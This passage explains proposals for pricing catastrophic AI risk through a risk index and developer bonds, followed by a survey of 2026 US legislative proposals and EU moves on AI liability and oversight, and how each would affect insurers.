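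AI Frontiers proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index to separate careful developers from careless ones. Independent assessors would score each company's safety practices, and a poor score would raise its payments. The index would determine much of the difference between developers' payments, so the payments would be only as accurate as the scores. If each developer had its own bonds, investors who distrusted a company's good score could still show their doubt by paying less for its bonds.

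Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds alone would reveal much. The contracts are complicated, developers know far more than investors, and someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. AI Frontiers replies in part that a failed sale would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. A sale might also fail because investors disliked the trigger or didn't understand the contract.

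### What legislators have proposed

As of December 2026, no known bill or law requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. American proposals have mostly concerned liability and government oversight, though both would affect what insurers charge.

In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would let people sue AI developers for negligence or under strict liability. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, explains that it would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could threaten the liability caps in AI companies' customer agreements. A developer and a business using its model could each be liable for the full loss when both contributed to it. This is the opposite of Trout's exclusive liability, and both companies' insurers might have to hold capital against the same claim.

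Senators from both parties were discussing a different bill in September. It would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary send auditors to test their products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Government test results could help insurers set prices if the law let insurers see them, but overriding state reporting rules could leave insurers with less evidence.

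On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Any of these bills would have to get past President Trump, who said in September that existing powers were adequate. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also prefers existing liability law to new rules, according to Eastland. In October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify consequences for failing to do so.

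The European Commission proposed a liability law specific to AI in 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025, according to CSIS. The EU extended its product liability rules to software and AI systems, but the older version produced few successful claims. Without a clearer law, an insurer in either place would have to guess how courts will treat a kind of disaster they have never seen.
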